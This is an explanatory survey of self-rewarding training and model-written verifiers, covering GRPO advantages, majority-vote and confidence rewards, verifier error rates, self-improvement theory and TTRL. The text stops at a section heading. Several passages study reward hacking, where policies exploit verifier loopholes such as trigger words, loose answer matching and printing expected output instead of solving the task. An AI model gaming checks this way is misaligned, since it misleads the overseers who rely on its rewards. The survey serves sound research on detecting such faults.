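# Self-rewarding and model-generated verifiers: when rewards written by a model help training, and when they fail without labels

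## What does it mean for a model to write its own reward?

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and developers train it in stages. The first stage, pretraining, teaches it to predict the next token across a large body of text. Later stages train it for particular behaviour, such as following instructions or solving mathematics problems. One later stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model, called the policy, produces answers, each answer receives a number called a reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely.

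The reward usually rests on a label, which is a trusted judgment from outside the models, such as a reference answer, a person's verdict or the result of an official test suite. Labels are expensive because every new task needs its own answer or test. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds that on the hardest tasks, human evaluators may need a model's help to find the errors at all. A model-written reward does without the label. A language model, often the policy itself, produces either the reward's value or the rule for computing it. It then matters how the reward is grounded, meaning what still ties it to real correctness, which could be program execution, formal proof, an independent source or some remaining labels.

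### From imitation to reward

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good responses. Developers collect prompts with such responses and train the model to raise the probability of each response token by token, using the pretraining objective on curated text, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*.

In preference training methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), each training item is a prompt with a preferred response and a rejected one. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. It needs no numerical reward and, in its basic form, no new responses sampled during training. The algorithm is the same whether the comparisons come from people, a reusable judge or the model's own rankings of its answers.

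In reinforcement learning, the policy trains on answers it has just produced, so the training data change as the policy does. Most recent progress in mathematics and code has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program compares the final answer with a reference, or runs the generated code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. A verifier is anything that judges a candidate answer, whether a program, a proof checker or another model. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the term RLVR to the Tülu 3 training recipe and its popularity to the DeepSeek-R1 model.

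*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes all these methods with one formula that has three parts: which texts the model trains on, what scores them, and how strongly the score changes the probability of each text. Fine-tuning gives every text a weight of 1, while reinforcement learning can also give a text a negative weight, which lowers its probability. A model-written reward changes only the second part, the source of the score.

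### The GRPO advantage, worked through

That paper also introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method in most of the experiments on model-written rewards. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and GRPO scores each answer against the others in its group. If answer $i$ has reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. An older method, PPO, commonly trains a second network about as large as the policy to estimate what reward to expect; in GRPO the group mean takes that network's place. Implementations also cap the size of each update, and many penalise drift from a reference copy of the model.

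Suppose the policy answers a mathematics problem eight times, and three answers receive reward 1 while the other five receive 0. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the standard deviation for $k$ rewarded answers in a group of $G$ as $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which is √15/8 here, or about 0.484. Each rewarded answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, or about +1.29, and each of the other five gets −0.375/0.484, or about −0.77, so the eight advantages sum to zero.

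If all eight answers receive the same reward, every $r_i$ equals $\mu$, every numerator is zero, and the prompt produces no update from the reward. (Implementations add a tiny constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero.) This happens whether the answers are all right or all wrong. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, all $G$ answers receive the same reward with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight samples, this probability is under 1% for a problem the policy solves half the time and 66% for one it solves one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates.

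The division by $\sigma$ is the contested step. If one answer in eight is rewarded, its advantage is +2.65 with the division and +0.875 without it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports the objection that the division favours questions on which the answers hardly vary. It also notes that dropping the division puts less weight on hard questions that the policy only occasionally gets right.

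GRPO calculates advantages from the eight rewards alone, without checking whether the answers are correct. Gupta and Joshi interpret it as amplifying whatever the verifier accepts. Suppose the three rewarded answers above all ended in 12 and were rewarded only because 12 was the most common answer in the group. Suppose also that the reference answer is 15, which two of the other five gave. Rewards based on the reference answer would give each of those two an advantage of +1.73. Majority voting gives them −0.77 instead, so training makes the correct answer less likely.

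### What the model supplies in place of the label

The example shows the simplest kind of model-written reward, which is computed only from the model's own answers and probabilities, without the reference answer that a label would supply. A majority-vote reward gives 1 to each sample whose final answer matches the most common one. A confidence reward is computed from the model's token probabilities. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) gives two common formulas for it. The first, self-certainty, is the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the model's next-token distribution. The second is the negative of the average entropy of the next-token distribution. Both are high when the model concentrates its probability on few tokens.

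*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) isolates that one substitution by running the same training with three different targets. Rewarding the policy for matching its own majority answer added 1.5 points of accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding it for matching the consensus of other models added 4.5 points, and rewarding it for matching the true answer added 5.5. But with a 7-billion-parameter policy trained on an easier problem set, the policy's own majority did slightly better than the other models' consensus, adding 9.0 points on MATH-500 compared with 8.5, while true answers added 10.5.

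A model can also judge answers, either by scoring a single answer or by choosing the better of two. A reference-free judge does this without a reference answer, and a generative verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The missing label is the reference answer for a mathematics problem, or a person's rating or preference for an essay or a conversation.

With a rubric, the model lists what a good answer to the prompt must contain, and a judge marks each item. The rubric replaces a label, which would have been an expert's own list of criteria. With a program, the model writes tests, a reward function or a checking script, and a computer runs it. The label here is the official test suite or a checker that a person wrote and vouched for. Rubrics and programs are both authored specifications, meaning that a model decides in advance what counts as success. Running a program reliably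 shows what it does, but not whether the model wrote the right test.

In the last kind, the model supplies the problems. One copy proposes tasks and another solves them. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system R-Zero rewards the proposer most for tasks on which the solver is about 50% confident. Here the missing label is a human-written problem together with its answer. The solutions must still be marked, so this kind is always combined with one of the others. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) notes that R-Zero marks answers to its invented questions by majority vote, the rule that the method TTRL applies to supplied test questions.

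Surveys classify these rewards differently. He and colleagues separate intrinsic rewards, which come only from the policy's own outputs, from external ones, which come from unlabelled text or from a check that is easier than the task. Yang, Fu and colleagues arrange supervision in five levels. The first requires a human judgment for every training item, the second uses reusable evaluators built on human criteria, and the third uses rewards that need no human evaluation. At the fourth, people no longer design the tasks, and at the fifth, all of these evolve together in a loop. They apply the levels to sources of supervision, not to whole systems, because one training pipeline often combines sources from several levels.

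### Two ways for a verifier to be wrong

A verifier can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of right answers it rejects. With invented counts for 1,000 answers:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Wrong answers | 120 | 480 | 600 |

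The false positive rate is 120/600, or 20%, and the false negative rate is 40/400, or 10%. The share of rewards that go to wrong answers is 120 out of 480, or 25%, and it also depends on how often the policy is right. On harder problems, where only 100 of 1,000 answers are right, the same error rates result in rewards for 90 right answers and 180 wrong ones.

In measurements collected by Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based checker on MATH-500 rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model checking the same problems rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. One trained reward model leaned towards rejection instead, rejecting 39.2% of right answers and accepting 2.0% of wrong ones.

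Almost all such figures come from a fixed set of answers, but training changes the answers that the judge sees. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained policies on grade-school mathematics against a reference-free judge, with their written reasoning suppressed. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. The judge must therefore have accepted at least 65% of wrong answers at the start and 92% at the end, even if it accepted every right one. Labels also contain errors, though usually fewer. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the annotations are incorrect in PRM800K, a set of solution steps that trained people carefully marked.

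### How many labels the author saw

A model may write a rubric or a checking program with or without labelled examples. It is given none in zero-shot authoring, one in one-shot authoring, and a handful in few-label authoring. An example might be a problem with its reference answer, or two responses and a note of which one a person preferred. The count includes every example the model uses to write rewards during the training run. If it writes a new rubric for each prompt using that prompt's reference answer, it has used as many labels as there are prompts, even though each rubric uses only one. Yang, Fu and colleagues make the same point about rewards that need a separately written answer for every task, which they consider close to ordinary per-item supervision.

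In this literature, "one-shot" can also mean training on a single problem. In an experiment that He and colleagues describe as one-shot reinforcement learning, they trained a small model for 100 passes on one mathematics problem at a time. The reward was the model's own confidence, which required no labels. By contrast, a rubric that a model wrote after seeing one labelled example may score answers to thousands of prompts. The number of training problems can therefore be small when the number of labels used to specify the reward is large, or the reverse.

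### Labels that enter unnoticed

In most papers, a "label-free" method is one that doesn't use reference answers to calculate the reward during training. Labels can still affect the result in at least four ways.

A reward written by a model can still depend on human labels through the model's earlier training. *JURY-RL* (2026) classes scoring by an outside language model as label-free because no human annotates anything. But developers have normally trained such a model on curated responses and human preferences, and its verdicts draw on them. Judges that train on their own verdicts are only partly different, since many start from a supervised model and keep human-written prompts or a human-designed marking format. Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, can also depend on human labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that methods without step annotations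 often still need to know whether the final answer was right.

The choice of prompts also carries information. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Zhang, Cheng and Chu, 2026) computes its rewards without answers but takes its problems from DAPO-Math-17K, a collection of problems already selected to suit reinforcement learning. TTRL goes further by training the policy on the test questions it will later be evaluated on, though without their answers, as *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (2025) describes.

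The third route is tuning the settings. He and colleagues tuned temperature, batch size, the penalty for drift and the number of samples separately for each of five rewards, while tracking accuracy on three competition sets that have answer keys. This does little harm to their main finding, because nearly all settings ended in decline anyway. A claim of success would be harder to accept, since a user without an answer key could not have found the good settings. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) describes the same problem in small classifiers rather than language models. It ranked 16 label-free rules by their loss on clean validation labels, and it acknowledges that selecting the winning rule required labels even though the rule itself did not.

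The choice of checkpoint, the saved state of the model that researchers test, probably matters most, because training on such rewards often ends in collapse, where accuracy falls sharply while the reward stays high. Zhang and colleagues saw every unsupervised method deteriorate eventually. For each run that had improved on its starting model, they therefore stopped training at the peak validation accuracy, which can only be found with an answer key, and tested that checkpoint. With this selection, the larger Qwen3 model averaged 63.1% when trained on their best unsupervised reward, a simple penalty on length, and 62.6% when trained with true answers.

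Two other papers suggest how much the choice of checkpoint matters. In *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), which compares methods of ordinary RLVR, picking checkpoints by their best score added 1.7 to 2.0 points over stopping every run at the same budget. The gap can be much larger when a model trains on its own outputs. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) simulated a rule that stops training after three consecutive declines. The rule reached 34–35% on pass@1, the paper's coding-style success measure, while checkpoints chosen in hindsight reached 37.8% to 47.9%, depending on the method.

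## What can such a reward teach, and how many errors can it carry?

Suppose a policy trains on verdicts about its own answers and sees no labels. Apart from the prompts, everything in the training signal then comes from the policy itself. A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits what such training can add. Let $C$ be the correct answers, $M$ the starting model, and $M'$ the model after training on its own samples and verdicts. With the prompts held fixed, $M'$ depends on $C$ only through $M$, so

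$$I(C; M') \le I(C; M)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount one quantity reveals about another. Sampling adds randomness, but randomness reveals nothing about which answers are correct. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, start from this puzzle: if self-training cannot create information that the model lacks, why should the model get better at anything?

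The inequality limits information, but a model can become more accurate without new information. The rules of sudoku and the printed digits determine the solution, yet finding it still takes work. Similarly, a model may have the information it needs to answer correctly but usually fail to do so. Self-training can then help if the model recognises good answers better than it produces them, or if training reduces the number of attempts it needs to find one.

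### Recognising a better answer

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn the first possibility into a measurable quantity, the generation-verification gap. Let $f(y \mid x)$ be the probability that model $f$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $S(f)$ be the model's expected true score, such as its accuracy. A verifier $g$ gives each answer a weight $w_g(x,y) \ge 0$, for example 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. Reweighting the model's answers produces a new distribution $f_g(y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\,w_g(x,y)$, and the gap is the resulting gain in score:

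$$\text{gap}(f,g) = S(f_g) - S(f)$$

In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. In the invented example used earlier, 400 of 1,000 answers are right, and the verifier accepts 360 right answers and 120 wrong ones. Accuracy is 75% among accepted answers and 40% among all answers, so the gap is 35 percentage points. A verifier that accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate would have a gap of zero. A second measure, the relative gap, divides the gain on each prompt by the largest gain possible. If all 1,000 answers came from one prompt, it would be 35/60, or 58%.

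This definition separates the value of the verdicts from other effects of training. When Song and colleagues fine-tuned two of their models on self-approved answers, accuracy after the first round rose by more than the gap, because fine-tuning also taught the models the required answer format. Someone comparing only accuracy before and after training would have attributed the extra gain to self-verification.

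They measured the gap on base models from 2023 and 2024, sampling 128 answers per prompt. On mathematics, the smallest models had a gap of about zero or below, even though they solved a fair number of the problems. With a suitable way of asking for the verdict, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation spent on pretraining. The task mattered as well, as these results in percentage points for the Qwen-2 family show:

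| Model size | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 13.87 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 29.09 | 0.79 | 2.09 | −0.07 |
| 72 billion | 41.45 | 0.28 | 8.82 | 16.99 |

The trivia result is easy to understand, because a model that recalls the wrong date for a battle usually has no second source to check it against. The Sudoku result is more surprising. Only the largest models benefited, even though the puzzles were only four squares by four and checking a filled grid is in principle far easier than filling it. The particular model has to be able to do the checking, however easy the task is to check in theory.

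The gap also shrinks with repeated self-training. On grade-school mathematics, it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models became more likely to answer correctly on one attempt but less likely to produce at least one correct answer in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that training removed rare correct answers because the models failed to recognise them.

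### Making a costly answer cheap

The second possibility concerns the cost of search. Huang and colleagues define a self-reward $r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)$ as a score that the starting model itself can give an answer, such as its confidence or its verdict as a judge. Sharpening is any process that moves the model towards the answers with the highest self-reward:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) \approx \arg\max_{y}\, r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)$$

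Their theory uses the log-probability of the whole answer as the self-reward. This is easy to compute for a given answer, but finding the answer that maximises it is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for every model. Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, can miss that answer. Suppose a model begins with A with probability 0.6 and with B with probability 0.4. After A, it spreads probability evenly over ten continuations, so each complete answer starting with A has probability 0.06. After B, one continuation has probability 0.9, so that complete answer has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding misses this most likely answer because it starts with A.

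Sampling $N$ answers and keeping the one with the highest self-reward is a practical substitute, but it takes $N$ times as much computation per question. Fine-tuning on the winners moves this computation into training, so the model can then give a similar answer in one attempt. Huang and colleagues tested the selection step with 50 samples on seven models and six tasks. Choosing the most likely sample often beat greedy decoding, and fine-tuning on the chosen answers kept a significant gain in the cases where they tried it. The starting model must give good answers enough probability, which they call coverage. If a good answer turns up once in 10,000 samples, a batch of 50 will contain it about 0.5% of the time.

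Reinforcement learning can sharpen too. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ on drift from the starting model, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\exp(r_{\text{self}}/\beta)$. If $r_{\text{self}}$ is the starting model's log-probability, this becomes $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$, training squares each probability and rescales, so three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 end at 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. Their order cannot change, and if the second answer is the correct one, sharpening makes it rarer. The method therefore depends on confidence tracking correctness. Huang and colleagues found that correct answers had noticeably higher log-probabilities than wrong ones for one small model, Phi3.5-Mini, on competition mathematics.

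### Modelling the whole course of self-training

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, try to predict where repeated self-training stops. They measure the solver by $U_s$, the average negative log-probability of an ordinary answer, and the verifier by $U_v$, the same quantity for an answer the model has selected from several of its own. Lower values stand for higher capability. Both fall at a rate set by the gap between them:

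$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E, \qquad E \approx k(U_s - U_v) - b$$

When $\alpha > \beta$, the solver improves faster than the verifier, the gap shrinks, and both curves flatten exponentially towards a limit. The curves fit the measured training runs well. Sun and colleagues call the model phenomenological, meaning that they chose equations to match the observed behaviour rather than deriving them from how networks learn. They also assume that the verifier starts ahead and that the two rates stay constant.

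The verifier's lead comes partly from how it is measured. The procedure discards answers that the model scored poorly, then selects the remaining one with the lowest uncertainty per token. Selecting for low uncertainty pushes $U_v$ below $U_s$ by itself, whether or not the model can tell right from wrong. Oddly, the formula for the limit also implies that a solver that starts worse can end up better. With $b = 0$, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and a verifier that starts at 6, a solver that starts at 10 ends at 2, while one that starts at 12 ends at 0. It seems safer to use the equations to extend a training curve already under way than to predict which model will improve most.

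Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, aim for proofs. In their setting the policy samples pairs of answers, rewards each by its current log-probability, trains on the differences with a DPO-style loss, and repeats the process with the updated model. The central quantity is the policy condition number:

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

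where $y_t^*(x)$ is the policy's own likeliest answer to prompt $x$ at round $t$. If that answer always has probability 0.5, then $\kappa_t = 2$. If it has probability 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.01 on the rest, $\kappa_t$ is 51, so a few very uncertain prompts can dominate the average.

Their result for a single round is negative. For $n$ training examples and a class $\Pi$ of possible models, there are hard cases in which every self-rewarding algorithm fails on a share of prompts of at least about $\sqrt{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi| / n}$. Failure here means that the updated policy gives its likeliest answer a probability of one half or less. After $T$ rounds, by contrast, the share of prompts on which the likeliest answer has probability at most $1-\delta$ is, up to constants and logarithms, no more than

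$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\,\bigl(1+\sqrt{nc}\bigr)^{-(T-1)/2}\right)$$

The second term, which represents the influence of the starting model, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues believe this is why self-rewarding works even when the starting model is poor.

The theorem assumes that the model class contains the ideal policy for the training objective. It also assumes that two constants, $c$ and $\gamma$, are above zero. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that the policy gives its most likely answer, over all prompts and all rounds. The constant $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely.

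For long answers, these constants are too small for the bound to be useful. If the most likely token has probability 0.95 at each of 500 steps, the whole answer has a probability of about $7 \times 10^{-12}$. With 10,000 examples per round and $\gamma$ no larger than 1, the expression above then exceeds 3,000, which is uninformative as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. The margin $\gamma$ can also be very small, because two solutions that differ by a comma may be almost equally likely. The bound can be informative for very short answers, such as a choice from a short list.

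The claim about poor starts has a further problem. Since $c$ is a minimum that includes the starting round, $1/\pi_0(y_0^*(x) \mid x)$ is at most $1/c$ for every prompt, so $\kappa_0 \le 1/c$. The second term in the brackets therefore never exceeds the first, and removing it at most halves the bound, however many rounds the training runs. The constant $c$ in the remaining term still depends on the starting model's least confident prompt.

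The theorem's definition of success does not include correctness, so a policy that gives 99% probability to a wrong answer counts as a success. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds are not aimed at any external preference, and that their guarantees do not extend to full Transformers, the architecture of current language models. Their reward is also a log-probability, whereas the best-known self-rewarding systems prompt the model to judge answers. The theorem describes how a policy becomes confident in its answers, much as majority-vote training on a fixed prompt tends to move the policy towards its most common answer.

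### How random errors weaken the signal

If a reward can only help when it tracks correctness, it matters how closely it has to do so. Let $r^*$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and suppose that the verifier's errors depend on nothing else. With false positive rate $\rho^+$ and false negative rate $\rho^-$, a right answer earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. One line covers both cases:

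$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,r^*$$

GRPO subtracts the group mean. If a share $p$ of the group is right, that mean is on average $\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)p$. The constant $\rho^+$ cancels in the subtraction, and the expected difference from the mean is

$$J\,(r^* - p), \qquad J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

The quantity in brackets is what a perfect verifier would have produced, so random errors multiply the learning signal by $J$. For example, a false positive rate of 0.3 and a false negative rate of 0.2 give $J = 0.5$. Right answers then get an average reward of 0.8, and wrong ones 0.3. If three of eight answers are right, the expected group mean is 0.4875. A right answer is on average 0.3125 above that mean instead of 0.625, and a wrong one is 0.1875 below it instead of 0.375, so both differences are halved but keep their sign. GRPO normally also divides by the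 group's standard deviation, which adds a further factor, as Gupta and Joshi note.

Two verifiers described earlier give realistic values of $J$. The rule-based checker on MATH-500 has $J \approx 0.90$, and the language model checking the same problems has $J \approx 0.50$, almost exactly the value in the worked example. Selecting accepted answers raises accuracy only if the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, that is, if $J > 0$. The generation-verification gap and the tolerance for errors therefore both depend on how these two acceptance rates compare.

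At $J = 0$ the reward carries no signal, and below zero it favours wrong answers. Song and colleagues remark that a small labelled set could reveal such a reversal and correct the weights. Above zero, learning should continue, but more slowly as $J$ falls. The noise in a 0-or-1 reward hardly falls when the signal does, so halving the signal roughly quadruples the number of samples needed to detect it equally clearly.

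Experiments that Gupta and Joshi collect support the general pattern, with exceptions. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, which gives $J = 0.2$, and a Qwen2.5-7B policy still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, even though $J$ was higher, at 0.4. In code experiments by Rad and colleagues at $J = 0.3$, the score was 16.0 with a verifier that made mostly false negatives, 14.6 with one that made mostly false positives, and 20.8 with clean rewards. The factor $J$ describes the average update at one moment and leaves out the policy's stability, the training budget and the algorithm's settings, any of which can turn slower learning into a lower final score.

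### Errors that a policy can learn to produce

The derivation assumed that errors fall at random among wrong answers. Suppose instead that a verifier's only mistake is accepting any answer that contains a certain word, and that 1% of the policy's wrong answers contain it. The false positive rate is 0.01 and $J$ is 0.99, which looks excellent. But the word always earns the reward, so training can make it more common. Once every wrong answer contains it, the false positive rate is 1 and $J$ is 0.

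Gupta and Joshi call an error random if it is independent of the question and the answer once correctness is known, and systematic if it depends on a property of the answer. A systematic false positive becomes exploitable when the policy produces that property often enough for training to reinforce it. They report controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which the damage depended on the trigger. When the word "python" triggered the reward, the policy finished with 0.6% accuracy, against 85.6% with a clean reward. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because using it brought too little reward compared with solving the problem.

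Programs contain such triggers by accident. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) looks for them by fuzzing, a software-testing technique that feeds a program many deliberately awkward inputs. Ray wrote loose and strict versions of three verifiers and ran both on the same generated answers. The loose math checker accepted the first matching number anywhere in a response. The loose tool-call checker verified only that a tool call, which is a structured request to another program, contained the required fields. The loose code checker ran a few visible tests and also accepted a program that merely printed the expected output.

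These careless checkers accepted 83.2%, 86.9% and 55.7% of wrong answers respectively, while the strict versions accepted none of the generated cases. Requiring a marked final answer cut the mathematics checker's false positive rate from 83.3% to 23.3%. Checking for contradictory answers made no further difference, and tightening the numerical tolerance removed the remaining false positives. For code, no longer accepting printed output as proof cut the rate from 55% to 26%, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero.

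Ray then let two simple optimisers choose among fixed answer templates using only the reward. On mathematics with the careless verifier, a template search reached an average reward of 0.967, while the strict verifier marked only 15.4% of its answers correct. With the strict verifier as the reward, both figures were 76.2%. No language model took part in this training, and the templates included answers designed to exploit the careless verifier's bugs. The result shows that reward feedback alone is enough to find such answers when they are available, but not how often a real policy would write them.

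### What happened with a real leaky test suite

Zhang (2026) tested that in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, using errors that nobody had planted. MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks that developers use for training, has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass them. A later extension, MBPP+, adds about a hundred automatically generated tests to each task. Of the untrained model's programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extra ones. These errors are persistent, meaning that the same wrong program gets the same reward every time it appears.

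One group of runs was rewarded using the original tests and the other using the extra tests. Everything else was identical: a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 1.5 billion parameters, 250 training tasks, GRPO with groups of eight, 400 steps, and five random seeds. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, publicly fixing the analysis before the data existed, and set 1.5 percentage points as the largest loss that would count as harmless. Both groups were scored with the extra tests on 292 tasks that neither had trained on.

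The policy trained with the stricter tests finished 0.20 points ahead of the one trained with the leaky tests, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. The one-sided upper limit on its lead was 0.75 points, half the permitted margin. The leaky tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training. They hardly hurt the policy's real ability, but an engineer watching only the reward would have seen progress that did not exist.

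The extra tests reject some correct programs, so some of the reward that seemed undeserved was in fact deserved. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed these tests and judged 47.57% to be truly wrong (interval 36.4% to 60.5%). This share was 68.84% under the first classification rules and fell as the audit found more faulty tests. For two other small models, the shares were 45.37% and 62.78%.

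The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests, whether truly wrong or not, barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter of the run to 15.2% in the last. Samples from the untrained models already contained the same kinds of wrong output. Zhang concludes that the leaky tests select errors the policy already makes, and that training does not teach the policy to exploit the tests. A preregistered continuation to 800 steps with the other two models found no growth either, though it could easily have missed a moderate rise in one of them.

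The evidence covers only short, simple tasks and models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The experiments could also have missed a true loss of between 0.2 and 1.5 points. Results on held-out tasks whose own tests leak were inconsistent. Under leaky rewards, the first model did 1.60 points worse and the second did 1.39 points better. Still, these false positives were systematic and did much less damage than the word "python" did. One difference is that a wrong program for one task gets no reward on the next, so no single habit is rewarded on every task.

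### When errors cancel across a batch

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, give that difference a mathematical form and apply it to majority voting. A training step adds up the updates from many prompts and applies the sum to one shared set of parameters. They write the update from majority-vote rewards in terms of the one that true labels would give:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{true}} + E_\perp$$

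The coefficient $\beta$ (unrelated to the earlier ones) measures shrinkage, which only shortens the step. $E_\perp$ is misdirection, the part at right angles to the true update. For random flips with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected update is $(1-2\varepsilon)\,G_{\text{true}}$, which has no misdirection. The factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is $J$ with both error rates equal to $\varepsilon$.

Errors that point in unrelated directions add up like a random walk, so their sum grows with the square root of the number of prompts, while the shared part of the true signal grows in direct proportion. If the errors share a direction, they grow as fast as the signal does. For a fraction $\varepsilon$ of wrongly labelled prompts in a batch of $B$, the size of the misdirection relative to the true update is

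$$R_\perp = \sqrt{\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}}$$

Here $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of one prompt's error and of its true update. The alignments $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how closely the errors and the true updates, respectively, point in the same direction across prompts. When 30% of labels are wrong, $s_e = s_g$ and $\rho_g = 0.02$, unrelated errors ($\rho_e = 0$) give a misdirection of 0.22 for a batch of 256 prompts and 0.06 for 4,096. If the errors are as aligned as the true updates ($\rho_e = 0.02$), the misdirection is 0.35 and 0.30, and a larger batch cannot reduce it below 0.30.

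To test this, Wilson and colleagues computed the updates that different rewards would produce on identical responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They report an estimated cosine, where 1 means the same expected direction as the true update and −1 the opposite:

| Reward | Rewards that are wrong | Cosine with the true update |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True labels, flipped by a rule based on length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
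| True labels, flipped by the same rule | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |

Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1. The length rule rejected the longest correct responses and accepted the shortest incorrect ones. It destroyed most of the useful direction, while random flips at the same error rate did not harm it. Majority-vote errors behaved like random ones on all five models examined. Rewards that favour one kind of response on every prompt did slightly worse: the estimate was 0.982 for a trained reward model and 0.975 for a confidence-weighted vote.

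This also qualifies the pessimistic calculation for a single prompt, in which a wrong majority makes the correct answer less likely. In batches of 64 to 128, a prompt's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output. Among 76 prompts with a wrong majority answer, the majority-vote update still raised the expected true reward on 82%. After 20 steps of training Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer became correct on 13 of 66 hard test problems where it had been wrong, although the policy had never trained on them. Training on other problems can evidently help with these. The ceiling argument still holds, because it limits the information in the whole model, not how well the model uses that information on each problem.

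True labels still worked better than majority-vote rewards over a full run. On MATH-500, the accuracy of the majority answer over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with true labels. Doubling the batch size did not eliminate the difference. Wilson and colleagues found that errors from successive steps accumulated slightly faster than they would in a random walk, even though each step looked nearly perfect.

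Their comparison of directions also leaves out prompts on which every sample has the same true reward, keeping 164 of 256 in the main batch. The policy never solves some of the omitted prompts. True labels produce no update on those, but a vote still rewards the most common wrong answer, and that reward enters real training. The measured agreement is therefore least informative about the hardest problems. Their effect on a long run is still unknown, because the training stopped at 20 steps and used a single model.

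## Can agreement or confidence stand in for the answer key?

A policy that answers the same question many times usually gives several different answers, and the most common one is right more often than a single sample would be. TTRL, short for test-time reinforcement learning, uses that answer in place of the reference. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, apply it to the questions of a benchmark, without their answers. For each question the policy writes $N = 64$ responses. A program extracts the final answer $a_i$ from each response and finds the most common one,

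$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

Response $i$ then gets the reward $r_i = \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}]$, which is 1 if its answer matches the majority answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO computes advantages from 32 of the 64 responses and updates the policy. When the same question appears again, the majority answer comes from the updated policy's new responses, so the target can change during training.

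### Two votes, worked through

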